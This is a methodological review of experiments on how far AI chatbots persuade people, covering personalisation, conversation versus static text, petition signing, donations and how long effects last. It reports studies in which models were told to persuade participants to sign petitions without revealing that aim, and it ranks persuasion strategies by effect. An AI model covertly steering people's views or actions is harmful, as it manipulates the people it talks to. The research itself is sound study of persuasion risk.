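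The 11 estimates vary about as much as they would by chance alone if the true effect were 0.43 points in every condition. (Cochran's Q, a standard measure of such variation, is about 10, and its expected value for 11 estimates of the same effect is also 10.) So, as with the debates with GPT-4, the fact that four estimates are significant and seven are not doesn't show that personalisation works in some conditions and fails in others. Conditions with a reward model average 0.67 points and those without extra training 0.39, but chance could easily produce a difference of that size too.

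The generic chatbots in these studies could also adapt to the person they were talking to. One of the eight strategies was deep canvassing, a technique from door-to-door campaigning in which the canvasser listens to people before offering arguments. For this strategy, the model was instructed to begin by drawing out the person's views, whether or not it also had a profile of them. For moral reframing, it was instructed to find out which values mattered to the person and then argue from those values. For debate, it had to rebut the person's own counter-arguments. Even a model instructed only to be persuasive could read what the person typed.

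The 0.43 points are therefore only the effect of giving the model information in advance, on top of whatever it learns in conversation. Suppose a chatbot that ignored everything people typed would move them by 5 points, a generic chatbot by 8.5 and a personalised one by 8.93. The information supplied in advance would add 0.43 points, but tailoring as a whole would account for 3.93. The studies measured the effects of generic and personalised chatbots but had no chatbot that ignored its users, so they cannot show the total effect of tailoring.

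The procedure may also have narrowed the gap between the two conditions. Everyone had just explained their view in a text box, including people whose model would never see the explanation, so they had an answer ready if a generic model asked what they thought. People who hadn't thought about an issue for years might reveal less when asked, and a profile could be more useful for persuading them.

Deep canvassing was 1.53 points less persuasive than the simple instruction to persuade, and moral reframing was 0.78 points less persuasive. This may not mean that adapting to people is useless or harmful, because a model that uses its turns to listen has fewer left for arguments. Conversations with deep canvassing contained an average of 0.9 to 2.5 fact-checkable claims, depending on the study, compared with 8 to 22 when the model was told to concentrate on information.

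A more direct test would be to check whether the profile helps less under deep canvassing, where the model asks people about themselves anyway, than under the information strategy. The studies randomised the profile and the strategy independently, so researchers could make this comparison. The published results break the personalisation effect down by study, type of model and training, but not by strategy. Even with this many participants, the comparison could detect only a fairly large difference.

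### What a conversation adds to a text

Comparing a chatbot with a static message might measure adaptation, since the message can't adapt to what the reader types. Hackenburg and colleagues found that a 200-word message by GPT-4o moved people 6.1 points, and that conversations with the same model moved them 2.94 points further. For GPT-4.5, a message moved people 6.9 points, and conversations moved them 3.60 points further.

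But a nine-minute conversation also gives people more to read and more time to think. GPT-4o's advantage over the static message was 2.94 points, and its conversations in the second round of the same study contained only about three checkable claims on average. If each extra claim added 0.30 points, as the association in these studies suggests, the extra claims would explain only about one point of that advantage, even if the static message had contained none.

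This rough calculation doesn't prove that adaptation accounts for the rest. The figure of 0.30 may not apply to static messages. Many arguments, such as an appeal to fairness, contain no checkable facts, and a longer conversation has room for more of them. People may also think more about an issue when they have to reply, or find it harder to dismiss someone who answers them. Models in the conversations also followed one of eight strategies, while the static messages had no assigned strategy.

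If conversation makes a profile partly redundant, the profile should help more in a static message, where the model has no other way to learn about the reader. The researchers could test this with data from the first round of Study 1, in which 749 people were assigned to a personalised static message and 754 to a generic one, but their estimate of the personalisation effect uses only conversations. Judging by the precision of their other estimates, groups of this size would give a margin of error of about 1.7 points either way, which is small enough to detect a large benefit but not a modest one.

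In each of their two US studies, Argyle and colleagues compared a generic message, a microtargeted message and two kinds of conversation. The first study, with 1,862 participants, was about immigration. The second, with 1,819, was about the place of teachers' social and political views in the classroom. GPT-4 always argued against the participant's initial position. In one kind of conversation it presented arguments directly over six turns, and in the other it used motivational interviewing, a counselling technique that helps people find their own reasons to change.

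The researchers expected the motivational interview to have the largest effect, followed by the direct conversation, the microtargeted message and the generic message. Instead, the last three had similar effects, and the motivational interview was often the weakest. On immigration, it had no clear effect. The other treatments shifted attitudes by roughly 2.5 to 4 percentage points compared with the control groups.

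With motivational interviewing, the model responded closely to what people said but offered no new information or arguments. This approach performed weakly, as did deep canvassing in the British studies. Both results suggest that responding closely to people does little to persuade them unless the model also uses what they say to make a better argument.

The two research teams' results on the value of conversation may differ less than Hackenburg and colleagues suggest when they describe theirs as a sharp contrast with recent smaller studies. In the British studies, conversation increased the effect of a static message by about half. A similar increase on the 2.5 to 4 points in the American studies would be 1.25 to 2 points, which Argyle and colleagues might have missed because they could reliably detect only differences larger than about 1.5 points. Their conversations were also short by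 design, with treatments lasting between seconds and a few minutes. Conversation may therefore help mainly when it goes on long enough for the model to say more than would fit in a message.

Their microtargeting finding is also compatible with a personalisation effect of 0.43 points, which their studies were too small to detect. It rules out a large advantage more convincingly, at least for the demographic and political facts they used.

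They also checked whether their treatments differed only in the intended way. They converted each text into a list of 1,024 numbers that represents its meaning, so that similar texts have similar lists. The full texts clustered by treatment. They then had GPT-4o summarise each text's main argument in one sentence and repeated the analysis on the summaries. These largely overlapped across treatments, which shows that the model made much the same arguments in each.

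This is a strength for the test of conversation, because differences in argument are unlikely to explain the result. It is more of a problem for the test of microtargeting, because GPT-4 may have changed little more than how it presented its arguments. The null result may therefore partly reflect a lack of tailoring, although a one-sentence summary could miss smaller changes, such as a better example.

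### Designs that could separate the parts

To isolate the effect of adaptation, researchers need two groups that read arguments of equal quality and length, but only one group's arguments should respond to what its members say. One participant could talk to the model as usual while the software saves the model's replies. A second participant, discussing the same issue from a similar starting position, would type their own messages but receive those saved replies. Both participants would read identical text, so any difference in persuasion must come from how well the text fits the person.

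Replies swapped between participants often make no sense. Someone who asks about the cost of a policy may receive an answer about its effect on nurses. This person may be less persuaded because the reply didn't address their question, in which case the experiment would exaggerate the value of adaptation. Pairing people who gave similar reasons would make the replies more coherent, but the replies would then suit the second person fairly well too, and the experiment would underestimate the value of adaptation.

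A less jarring version would have the model write its main arguments before the conversation begins. In one group, it would present them in a fixed order, with only a sentence or two to answer each message. In the other, it could choose and change its arguments freely, within the same limit on length and number of claims. Both groups' conversations would be coherent, and the difference between the groups would measure how much the model gains by choosing its arguments in response to the person. It would not include the benefit of the brief answers, which both groups receive.

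Researchers can also have a third participant read the saved conversation between the model and the first participant, and so see the same arguments without taking part. If reading a conversation persuades people as much as having one, the extra content explains the advantage of chat over static text. If reading persuades them less, either adaptation or active participation must matter, and swapped replies could help show which.

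Salvi et al., Hackenburg et al. and Argyle et al. used none of these designs. The single-message condition in *Just the Facts* did the reverse by removing the exchange and keeping the tailoring.

A simpler experiment would vary the profile and the format at the same time. Suppose it produced these persuasive effects:

| | Generic | Personalised | Personalisation effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static message | 6 | 7 | 1 |
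| Conversation | 9 | 9.4 | 0.4 |

The profile adds 1 point to a static message but only 0.4 to a conversation. The difference of 0.6 points suggests that the conversation supplies some of what the profile would have provided. This design doesn't require the model to behave strangely, and Study 1 by Hackenburg and colleagues already contained all four conditions. But researchers need far more participants to compare two personalisation effects than to measure one.

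### When the value of prior information is the right question

The usual comparison with a generic chatbot is still appropriate for deciding whether to use personal data. If a company stores information about people and gives it to its model, the benefit is the difference between a personalised chatbot and a generic one that can hold a conversation, because nobody would release a chatbot that ignores what its users type. The same comparison applies when a regulator considers forbidding political chatbots from using personal data. According to the British studies, such a rule would reduce the average persuasive effect by about 0.43 points, however much the models gain from adapting to people as they talk.

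This answer holds only for conversations and information similar to those studied. Participants in the British studies were paid and talked to the model at some length. A member of the public who types only a few words gives a generic chatbot much less information, so a profile might make a bigger difference. Emails and advertisements get no information from their readers, so the relevant comparison is between two static messages. A chatbot with months of someone's past conversations would also have information that the profiles in these studies lacked.

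Comparing a model given people's profiles with a generic chatbot doesn't reliably show how much tailoring people encounter. The difference in persuasion could be small because tailoring hardly matters, or because the generic chatbot learns enough in conversation to get most of the gain from tailoring. Banning profiles would have little effect in either case, but in the second the chatbot could still tailor its arguments by asking people about themselves.

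## Choosing an outcome: ratings, attitudes or behaviour

Researchers have to choose an outcome to measure as well as a comparison for the personalised model. The table orders the possible outcomes by how far they are from action.

| Outcome | Example | What can change it without changing the outcome in the row below |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived persuasiveness | Rating a message from 1 to 7 for how convincing it is | Good writing, or an argument the reader already accepted |
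| Attitude | Agreeing with a policy on a scale of 0 to 100 | New facts about an issue on which the person has no wish to act |
| Stated intention | Saying how likely one is to sign a petition | Enthusiasm that soon fades, or a wish to sound public-spirited |
| Behaviour at some cost | Signing with one's real name, or giving away money | – |

People don't have to pass through these stages in order. Someone who has agreed with a petition for years may sign it because a chatbot brought it up, without any change in attitude.

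Reviews often combine several of these outcomes. The seven studies in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* measured anything from ratings of messages to compliance with a request. The researchers sensibly took from each study the outcome closest to a real change in belief or behaviour, but the results of two studies in such a review may still differ only because they measured different things.

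### Ratings of messages

Ratings are easy to collect because one participant can rate many messages and researchers don't have to measure opinions beforehand. However, as Noels and colleagues point out, a reader can rate a message as very persuasive without changing their own view. For example, a lifelong opponent of nuclear weapons may find an argument for disarmament excellent, but it can't convert them because they already support disarmament.

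People's impressions of a chatbot can change without affecting what they do. *Sensed but Not Told* describes earlier experiments in which researchers varied a chatbot's emotional language and the personality it expressed in conversations about charitable giving. These changes affected participants' trust and empathy but had no consistent effect on donations.

Researchers who use ratings can point to a meta-analysis, *The relationship between the perceived and actual effectiveness of persuasive messages*, which found a correlation of 0.41 between perceived effectiveness and attitude. If this means that people who rate a message highly also tend to agree with it more, it still doesn't follow that the message with the higher average rating changes more minds. Suppose three people read advertisement A and three others read advertisement B:

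| | Ratings | Attitude change (points) | Average rating | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3, 5, 7 | 1, 3, 5 | 5 | 3 |
| B | 2, 4, 6 | 2, 4, 6 | 4 | 4 |

Across the six readers, ratings and attitude change have a correlation of 0.83, yet message A has the higher ratings and message B changes attitudes more. An experiment on personalisation has to rank two kinds of message, personalised and generic, so a correlation across individual readers does not justify relying on ratings. Researchers would need to know whether messages with higher average ratings also tend to change attitudes more.

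### Participants who guess the purpose

Participants face no consequences for their survey answers, so they may give the answers they think the researchers want. Psychologists call this a demand effect. Participants can easily guess the purpose of a persuasion experiment, because they answer a question, see an argument and then answer the same question again.

The evidence suggests that demand effects are smaller than researchers might fear. *Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026) cites a test by Mummolo and Peterson with over 12,000 participants, in which telling people the hypothesis did not change the treatment effects. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,500 people on British policy issues, in which disclosing a chatbot's persuasive intent reduced persuasion. If participants had mainly wanted to please the researchers, disclosure should have increased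 it.

A shopping experiment, *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), provides similar evidence. When a chatbot promoted certain products, about 61 per cent of participants chose one of them. A "Sponsored" label and a warning that the chatbot would promote some products reduced this to 55.5 per cent. Some participants may still have tried to please the researchers, since others who resented being persuaded could have outweighed their effect on the results.

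Researchers can also check for demand effects in their own data. *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023) asked participants what the study was about, and most thought it concerned opinions on social media or the use of writing assistants. In *How social media creators shape mass politics* (2025), 73 per cent of respondents listed effects on political attitudes as one purpose of the study, so the researchers could not assume that participants were unaware of its aim. They instead used official turnout data to identify the 28 per cent of participants who said they had voted but had not. Although these participants had already given one false answer that made them look good, the treatment effects among them were nearly the same as among people who reported their turnout accurately.

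The 28 per cent figure is also a reason not to treat reported behaviour as actual behaviour. If a personalised message made people more willing to say that they had voted, a survey would show higher turnout even if no more people had voted.

Demand effects distort estimates of the personalisation effect less than estimates of the persuasive effect. If the personalised and generic groups feel the same pressure to agree, that pressure cancels out when they are compared. It doesn't cancel out if participants see both versions and can guess which one the researchers expect to win, or if a message contains so much personal detail that participants can guess the purpose of the study. Behavioural outcomes offer some protection because participants have to give up money to please the researchers, but the protection is limited when the amount is a few pence.

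### Which outcomes the personalisation studies used

If personalisation affects ratings more readily than attitudes, the choice of outcome might explain why only some studies found gains. The table covers experiments that compared a personalised model with a version that lacked the personal information.

| Study | Outcome | Result of personalisation |
|---|---|---|
| Matz and colleagues, Study 4 | Ratings of advertisements, willingness to pay | Gain for a trip, no clear gain for sneakers |
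| *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* | Ratings, likes, donations | No clear gain in ratings or likes for GPT-4.5's posts; higher donations in Study 2, with GPT-4.5's and human-written posts analysed together |
| *Sensed but Not Told* | Ratings and attitudes | Gain on both, but the instructions also differed |
| Hackenburg and Margetts | Attitudes | No gain |
| Argyle and colleagues | Attitudes | No clear gain |
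| Salvi and colleagues | Attitudes | Apparent gain that chance could explain |
| British studies by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues | Attitudes | Gain of 0.43 points |
| Lin and colleagues, Poland | Stated vote and likelihood of voting | No clear gain in votes, some gain in likelihood of voting among one candidate's supporters |

The results fit this explanation only loosely. The large experiments on attitudes found little or no effect of personalisation, while Matz and colleagues found a clear gain in ratings and Simchon and colleagues found that matched advertisements were rated higher. But the rating studies also tended to advertise products, to use personality traits or to compare matched messages with mismatched ones, so the choice of outcome isn't the only possible explanation. And personalisation did not improve the ratings of GPT-4.5's donation appeals, even in Study 2, where personalised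 appeals as a whole raised more money than generic ones.

A better test is to measure both outcomes in the same people. *Sensed but Not Told* found that the advantage in ratings shrank after participants learned that the model could read their body signals, but found no evidence that the advantage in attitude change differed before and after the disclosure. This would be expected if knowing about a tactic makes people think less of the persuader without weakening the argument. However, with only 24 participants, the study could easily have missed a change in the attitude advantage.

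### An experiment with real petitions

The evidence on behaviour comes mainly from *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, in which Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues measured attitudes and actions in the same people. Their two experiments collected 17,950 responses from 14,779 adults in the United Kingdom, again recruited through Prolific. Study 1 had 8,000 participants in September 2025, and Study 2 had 9,950 in March 2026.

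Each study used eight real petitions, such as one by Liberty against facial recognition and one by the Woodland Trust on protecting trees. The software picked one at random for each participant, who rated their support for the petition and for the organisation behind it on seven-point scales. They then talked to a model for two to ten turns and gave the same ratings again. Conversations lasted seven minutes on average. The model was instructed to persuade the participant to sign without revealing that aim. About a fifth of participants were in a control group, where the model discussed a neutral topic such as recycling or artificial sweeteners.

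Afterwards the researchers asked everyone whether they wanted to sign. Those who said yes had to open a separate page, enter their name and email address, agree to receive updates from the organisation and click a button. Only people who completed every step counted as having signed, and their details went to the real petition.

The table gives the persuasive effects, with those on attitudes in standard deviations.

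| Outcome | Study 1 | Study 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Signing the petition | +12.8 points | +19.7 points |
| Giving part of one's bonus to the organisation | +£0.08 | Not measured |
| Clicking up to 100 times to earn money for it | +2.3 clicks | Not measured |
| Choosing it over another charity | +11.3 points | +6.1 points |
| Support for the petition | +0.07 to +0.20, depending on the prompt | +0.15 |

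The effect on clicking was no longer statistically significant when the researchers left out the petition about child poverty. The effects on signing remained when they left out any one issue.

Study 2 also tested eight strategies, each with about 1,000 participants. Depending on the strategy, the model made vivid emotional appeals, helped people plan when and how to act, led them through a series of growing commitments, asked them to imagine regretting inaction, treated them as the kind of people who act on their values, gave them information about the issue, or told them what one person's action achieves. The eighth strategy let the model combine the other seven.

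Every strategy increased signing. The combined strategy increased it most, by 23.7 points, followed by planning (21.2) and growing commitments (20.6). Facts about the issue increased it least, by 16.2 points, even though they were among the best strategies for increasing support for the petition. In Study 1, information about the petition raised support by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for other prompts, but the effects on signing were nearly equal, at 12 and 13 points.

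Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues then compared the two kinds of effect across conditions. Across the 15 conditions of Study 1 (five models and three types of persuasive conversation), the correlation between a condition's effect on support and its effect on signing was 0.05. Across the eight strategies of Study 2, it was 0.18. Neither correlation differed significantly from zero, and the researchers concluded that findings about attitudes may be a poor guide to behaviour.

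### How large a correlation the studies could have missed

The number of participants makes these correlations look more certain than they are. Each condition supplies only one point on the graph, so Study 2 has eight points however many people took part. A standard method for calculating a rough confidence interval first converts the correlation *r* into a number *z* whose error is easier to describe:

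*z* = ½ ln((1 + *r*) / (1 − *r*)), with a standard error of 1 / √(*n* − 3)

Here *n* is the number of conditions. For Study 2, *z* is 0.18 and its standard error is 1/√5, or 0.45. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors gives a range from −0.69 to 1.06, which converts back to correlations from −0.60 to 0.79. The last row of the table combines the studies, assuming both estimate the same correlation.

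| | Conditions | Correlation | Rough 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1 | 15 | 0.05 | −0.47 to 0.55 |
| Study 2 | 8 | 0.18 | −0.60 to 0.79 |
| Both | 23 | 0.09 | −0.37 to 0.51 |

The studies could therefore have missed a moderately strong correlation. Study 1 may have been even less able to detect one than its 15 conditions suggest, because those conditions are combinations of the same models and prompts and so aren't independent.

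Errors in the individual estimates widen the range further. If the eight strategies were equally good at producing signatures, the researchers' test of the differences would give a value of about 7. It gave 22.42, which suggests that about 7/22.42, or 31 per cent, of the variation in the signing estimates is chance. Chance variation that is unrelated to attitudes pulls a correlation towards zero, in this case to √0.69, or 83 per cent, of its true size. An observed correlation of 0.79, the upper limit for Study 2, would then correspond to a true one of about 0.95. But errors can also raise a correlation, because a condition that happens to receive unusually persuadable people will do well on both outcomes.

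So the correlations alone don't establish that effects on attitudes and behaviour are unrelated. Two other results are better evidence that they differ. The first is from Study 2, where the information strategy produced a signing rate about 4 points below the average of the other strategies. The researchers had decided before collecting the data to examine this strategy. With groups of this size, the margin of error is at most about 3.3 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. In Study 1, however, the information prompts did about as well as the others on signing. The safer conclusion is that facts about an issue add little to signing compared with other approaches, while they add a good deal to support.

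The other result is that, in Study 1, conditions in which people reported learning more had larger effects on support (*r* = 0.87), but not on signing (*r* = −0.15). The same rough method gives intervals of 0.65 to 0.96 and −0.61 to 0.39, which don't overlap. This comparison is still somewhat biased towards attitudes, because learning and support are both survey answers, and people who tend to give high answers will raise both.

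### Changing minds and mobilising supporters

Attitudes and behaviour could diverge because the effects on them depend on different people. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues found that effects on attitudes came mainly from people who did not already support the petition, while effects on behaviour came mainly from those who did. A supporter has little room to move on a seven-point scale but may not have signed yet, whereas an opponent can become much less opposed and still refuse to sign.

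Suppose 50 people rate their support for a petition at 3 out of 7 and another 50 rate it at 6. One chatbot presents facts, which move the first group to 4 and leave the second unchanged. Average support rises by half a point, but nobody signs. Another chatbot helps people plan when to sign, and 20 people in the second group do, though no one's rating changes. Which chatbot ranks higher depends on whether the experiment measures attitudes or behaviour, even though both were useful to the campaign.

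The split between supporters and others came from an exploratory analysis rather than a planned main test. The researchers checked whether it arose only because supporters were already near the top of the scale, and concluded that it did not. The split also fits the design of the strategies, several of which aimed to turn existing views into action.

### A ranking that carried over from attitudes to donations

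Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, found a case in which attitudes and behaviour agreed. Their Study 3 compared AI models with 19 professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm. In text conversations about policy issues, the canvassers moved people's attitudes 6.9 points more than a control conversation, and AI moved them 5.9 points more than the canvassers.

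Study 4 measured how much of a £1 bonus participants gave to charity after a conversation. The researchers chose a charity that the firm knew well, Save the Children, for which it had raised £824,297 between 2016 and 2023. They paid 18 canvassers £140 an hour, with prizes for the best. The 2,888 participants in the analysis talked to a canvasser, to Claude Opus 4.6 or, in the control group, to a model that discussed a non-political topic.

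Claude raised donations by 21.3 per cent of the bonus, or about 21 pence per person, compared with the control group (confidence interval 16.6 to 26.0). The canvassers raised them by 6.6 per cent (1.5 to 11.6). More people gave after talking to Claude than after talking to a canvasser, and those who gave also gave more. However, the canvassers worked in an unusual setting, typing to strangers without being able to paste in prepared text, so the result may not apply to conversations on a doorstep.

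Participants' ratings of their conversation partners are weak evidence of how persuasion works. In a study by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, participants rated Claude above the canvassers on all seven mechanisms the researchers asked about. The largest gap was for help with planning, even though Claude's instructions were to explain what donations achieve. The researchers acknowledge that participants may have rated Claude higher on every mechanism partly because they felt generally convinced.

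The donation result is compatible with the petition studies, which compared AI conditions with one another, whereas the donation result compares Claude with canvassers. Even the weakest strategy in Study 2 produced a large increase in signatures, so the differences between strategies were small enough for their ranking to change from one outcome to another. Claude's lead over the canvassers was much larger, so it is more likely to appear whichever outcome researchers choose.

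AI also used a different approach for each outcome. In the attitude studies, the models presented information about the issue. For donations, the researchers had them explain what a contribution achieves, because that strategy had worked in the petition experiments. Someone raising money who had seen only the attitude results would have been right to choose AI over canvassers, but might have given it a worse prompt. The size of AI's lead also differed, with an effect nearly twice the canvassers' on attitudes but more than three times theirs on donations.

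One case in which the attitude and donation rankings match is also weak evidence that they generally do. With two persuaders there are only two possible orders, so the rankings would match half the time even if attitudes and donations were unrelated.

The main evidence for a general rule comes from an older paper, O'Keefe's (2021) *Persuasive Message Pretesting Using Non-Behavioral Outcomes*, which compared effects within 317 studies of 22 ways to vary a message. The relative effectiveness of messages was "strikingly similar" across attitudes, intentions and behaviour, and intentions were an especially good guide to behaviour. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues cite the paper among research showing that effects on attitudes and behaviour do not always correspond, but its main conclusion is that they usually agree. Conversations that can both inform and mobilise may be an exception. The petition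 studies are a good reason to measure behaviour directly, but they don't justify discarding everything researchers have learned from measuring attitudes.

### What this means for personalisation

The best estimate of the personalisation effect, 0.43 points, comes from studies of attitudes, and the effect on behaviour may not be equally small. A profile might be more useful for mobilising people than for changing their minds, because if it shows that someone already supports a cause, the model can skip the arguments and help them act. The Polish result on likelihood of voting would fit this idea, but it is weak evidence.

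There are also reasons to expect little from personalisation. A model without a profile can find out whether someone supports a cause by asking. The eight strategies in the petition study differed greatly, yet each raised signing by 16.2 to 23.7 points, so the choice of strategy seemed to matter less than having the conversation at all. Personalisation could even backfire when people are then asked for their name and email address, if they feel that the chatbot already knows too much.

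Few studies have tested whether personalisation changes behaviour. The two petition studies and the canvasser study did not vary whether the model had information about the participant. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* compared personalised and generic appeals for real money, but in short posts rather than conversations. Google DeepMind has used behavioural tasks in its persuasion tests, but these raise separate questions about what information the model had.

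A direct test could randomise the profile within the petition design and report results separately for people who did and did not already support the petition, since an average over everyone could hide a gain among supporters. Researchers should also vary the order of the final questions. In the petition studies, participants rated their support just before being asked to sign, and someone who has just declared strong support may feel obliged to sign. If half the participants decided about signing first, the researchers could see whether the rating itself had affected behaviour. They would need large groups, because even two groups of 1,000 can leave a margin of error of more than 4 percentage points on the difference in signing rates.

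### Small costs and paid attention

Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues say the actions they studied required relatively little of participants, and they leave open whether the effects would extend to decisions such as getting vaccinated. Signing a petition takes a minute. The donations came out of a bonus participants had only just received, and people may give up part of an unexpected pound for a cause they would not support from their salary.

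Experimenters can learn more from a choice by following it with a second decision. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, participants chose a product and then decided whether to keep it or take cash. Those the chatbot had persuaded kept their products about as often as those who had chosen without active persuasion. This suggests that they valued the products and hadn't picked them just to finish the task.

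Payment also secures participants' attention, which a campaign has to compete for. These studies paid participants about £12 an hour to talk with a chatbot. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, argues that getting people's attention is harder than persuading them. If a charity invited 100 people to chat and two accepted, an effect of 12.8 percentage points among those two would produce an average of about 0.26 extra signatures.

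Personal information might help persuade people to start a conversation. If a charity's personalised invitation led three people to chat instead of two, the charity would gain 50% more signatures, even if personalisation made no difference once the conversation began. An experiment that pays everyone to take part cannot detect this gain.

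## Measuring whether the effect lasts

A signature stays on a petition even if the signer soon forgets the conversation that led to it, but an attitude can drift back. To find out how much of a change survives, researchers survey the same people again days or months later. They then calculate retention, the share of the immediate persuasive effect that is still present:

retention = persuasive effect at the later survey / immediate persuasive effect

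Each effect is a difference between people exposed to persuasion and a control group, so the control group has to answer the later survey too. In the first British study by Hackenburg and colleagues, people who had talked to GPT-4o were 8.80 points closer to its position than the control group straight after the conversation and 3.17 points closer a month later, so 36 per cent of the effect remained.

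Retention is the later effect divided by the initial one, and both should be calculated from the same people. Suppose a conversation moves 50 people by 12 points and another 50 by 4, an average of 8, and nobody's view changes afterwards. If 25 of the first group and 45 of the second answer the later survey, their average is (25 × 12 + 45 × 4) / 70, or 6.9 points. Dividing this by the original 8 gives a retention of 86 per cent, although the effect has not faded. The 70 people who answered both surveys also averaged 6.9 points in the first, so using only their answers gives the correct figure of 100 per cent.

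To measure whether the effect lasted, Hackenburg and colleagues used only people who took both surveys. The first GPT-4o conversation had about the same immediate effect on these people (8.80 points) as on all participants (8.43 points).

### Follow-ups of persuasive conversations

| Study | People | Delay | Immediate effect (points) | Later effect (points) | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
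| Hackenburg and colleagues, first conversation | About 7,060, including the static group | 1 month | 8.80 | 3.17 | 36% |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, static message | As above | 1 month | 6.05 | 3.00 | 50% |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, second conversation | About 19,070 | 1 month | 8.99 | 3.75 | 42% |
| Lin and colleagues, US presidential election | Over 2,000 at the start | Over a month | 2 to 3 | – | About a third |
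| Costello and colleagues, Study 1 | 774 at the start | 2 months | 16.8 | – | No measurable fading |

Sample sizes calculated from the statistics in the supplement imply that about a third of the British respondents to the first survey did not answer the second. If everyone who left had gone back to their original view, the later effect of the second conversation would have been about 2.5 points instead of 3.75, and retention would have been 28 per cent.

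Hackenburg and colleagues reported that conversations retained 36 and 42 per cent of their effect, both in their July 2025 preprint and in the version that *Science* accepted. Only the static message retained about half. All three estimates are imprecise. If the errors at the two surveys are independent, the 95 per cent confidence intervals are roughly 24 to 48 per cent for the first conversation figure, 32 to 52 for the second and 23 to 76 for the static message.

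The US figure comes from a referee's summary in the *Peer Review File, Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*, which the journal published with the study. A third of a 2-to-3-point effect is at most one point on a 0-to-100 scale. The referee also noted that the follow-up did not measure behaviour such as turnout or donations.

The effects of the conspiracy conversations seem to have lasted much longer, but the studies differ in too many ways to show why. One possible explanation is that someone who learns that their favourite evidence for a conspiracy theory is false may have no reason to return to the theory, whereas a British participant who has heard one side of an argument about housing will probably hear the other side later.

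### Why the personalisation effect may fade at a different rate

All the figures in the table describe persuasive effects, not the additional effect of personalisation. To learn how long that additional effect lasts, researchers would have to resurvey a personalised group and a generic group and compare them. Hackenburg and colleagues resurveyed both, but their published tables combine the two groups at the follow-up. Costello and colleagues had no generic group. There seems to be no published estimate of how much of a personalisation effect remains after a delay.

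It is tempting to apply the retention of the persuasive effect to the personalisation effect, which would leave about 0.17 of the 0.43 points after a month. However, the personalisation effect is a small difference between two large effects, so a slight difference in how fast they fade can double it or wipe it out. Suppose a generic conversation has an immediate effect of 8.5 points and retains 40 per cent of it, or 3.40 points. A personalised conversation starts at 8.93 points:

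| Retention of the personalised conversation | Effect after a month | Remaining personalisation effect | Share of the original 0.43 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 38% | 3.39 | −0.01 | None |
| 40% | 3.57 | 0.17 | 40% |
| 42% | 3.75 | 0.35 | 82% |

The British follow-up found such a difference. Among people who took both surveys, the GPT-4o conversation was 2.75 points more persuasive than the static message at first, but only 0.17 points more persuasive a month later, even though each format kept between a third and a half of its effect. In a separate analysis, Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that the lead shrank by 2.84 points (confidence interval 0.47 to 5.21), so it fairly clearly shrank, but how much of it was left is uncertain. If the advantage of personalisation fades as fast as the advantage of conversation did, almost none of it will remain after a month.

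The effect of personalisation may last because people remember tailored arguments better when they connect them with their own reasons. Someone who opposes a new railway because of its cost, for example, may think of the model's answer whenever the cost comes up again. But personalisation may instead persuade by making people feel understood, and its effect may fade when that feeling passes, perhaps within days. None of these follow-ups tested either hypothesis.

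The British results are evidence against a stronger version of the first hypothesis, that answering people's own reasons makes a change permanent. Half of the conversations used those reasons. If these conversations had kept their whole effect, overall retention would have been about 50 per cent even if the generic ones had lost all of theirs. The estimates are lower, at 36 and 42 per cent, although the interval for the second conversation just reaches 50. Tailoring to stated reasons is therefore unlikely to explain by itself why the effect of the conspiracy conversations lasted.

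To test the two hypotheses, researchers could randomise what the model personalises. In one group it would choose arguments to suit each person but present them in a standard tone, and in another it would use standard arguments but acknowledge the person's situation and feelings. If memory matters, the first group's advantage over a group with no personalisation should last longer than the second's. The follow-up could also ask people which arguments they remember, but only after the attitude questions, so that it doesn't remind them of the arguments before their attitudes are measured.

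Hackenburg and colleagues could already compare their personalised and generic groups after a month, but the result would probably be inconclusive because even their sample is small for detecting an effect of a fraction of a point.

### What can distort a follow-up

Analysing only people who answered both surveys doesn't help if different kinds of people drop out of the personalised and generic groups. Suppose 67 of 100 people in the generic group return, but only 65 of 100 in the personalised group, because two found the tailoring intrusive. If those two would have ended up 6 points less persuaded than the other 65, their absence raises the personalised group's average by 12/67, or 0.18 points. This is about as large as the personalisation effect would be if 40 per cent of it lasted.

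In the British studies, dropout differed at most slightly between conditions at the first survey. Study 3 lost 3.6 per cent of people in personalised conversations and 3.0 per cent of those in generic ones before the final question (*p* = 0.03). The other two studies showed no clear difference, so this one may be due to chance. But the supplement compares dropout between conditions only at the first survey, not a month later, when a third of people had left. One referee of the US study suspected that people willing to keep talking to a chatbot might also be more open to persuasion by one, and asked how many participants had dropped out after a month.

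Asking people the same attitude questions repeatedly can make a persuasive effect appear to last longer or fade faster than it otherwise would. People who remember the answer they gave after the conversation may repeat it a month later to seem consistent, while those who remember their original answer may return to it. After the second set of attitude questions, Hackenburg and colleagues showed people their scores from before and after the conversation and asked them to explain any change, which may have strengthened these memories. Someone who has just explained in writing why they moved from 40 to 55 may defend the new position more firmly than someone who wasn't asked to explain it. The control group also saw its scores but had less change to explain, so comparing the groups doesn't remove the problem.

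Answering attitude questions immediately after a persuasion attempt may help to preserve its effect. Researchers can test this by leaving out those questions for a random part of both the persuaded group and the control group. If the effect at the follow-up is smaller among people who were not asked them, answering them probably helped to preserve it.

Debriefing can undo some of the effect. At the end of the British sessions, the researchers told participants that an AI had written what they read, that its task was to persuade them and that such models can be inaccurate. They also encouraged anyone whose views had changed to think about how and why. The 36 and 42 per cent are therefore what remained after debriefing, and more might remain after a conversation with a political chatbot that gives no such explanation. But the debriefing may have made little difference, since the static-message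 group received it too and kept about half of its effect.

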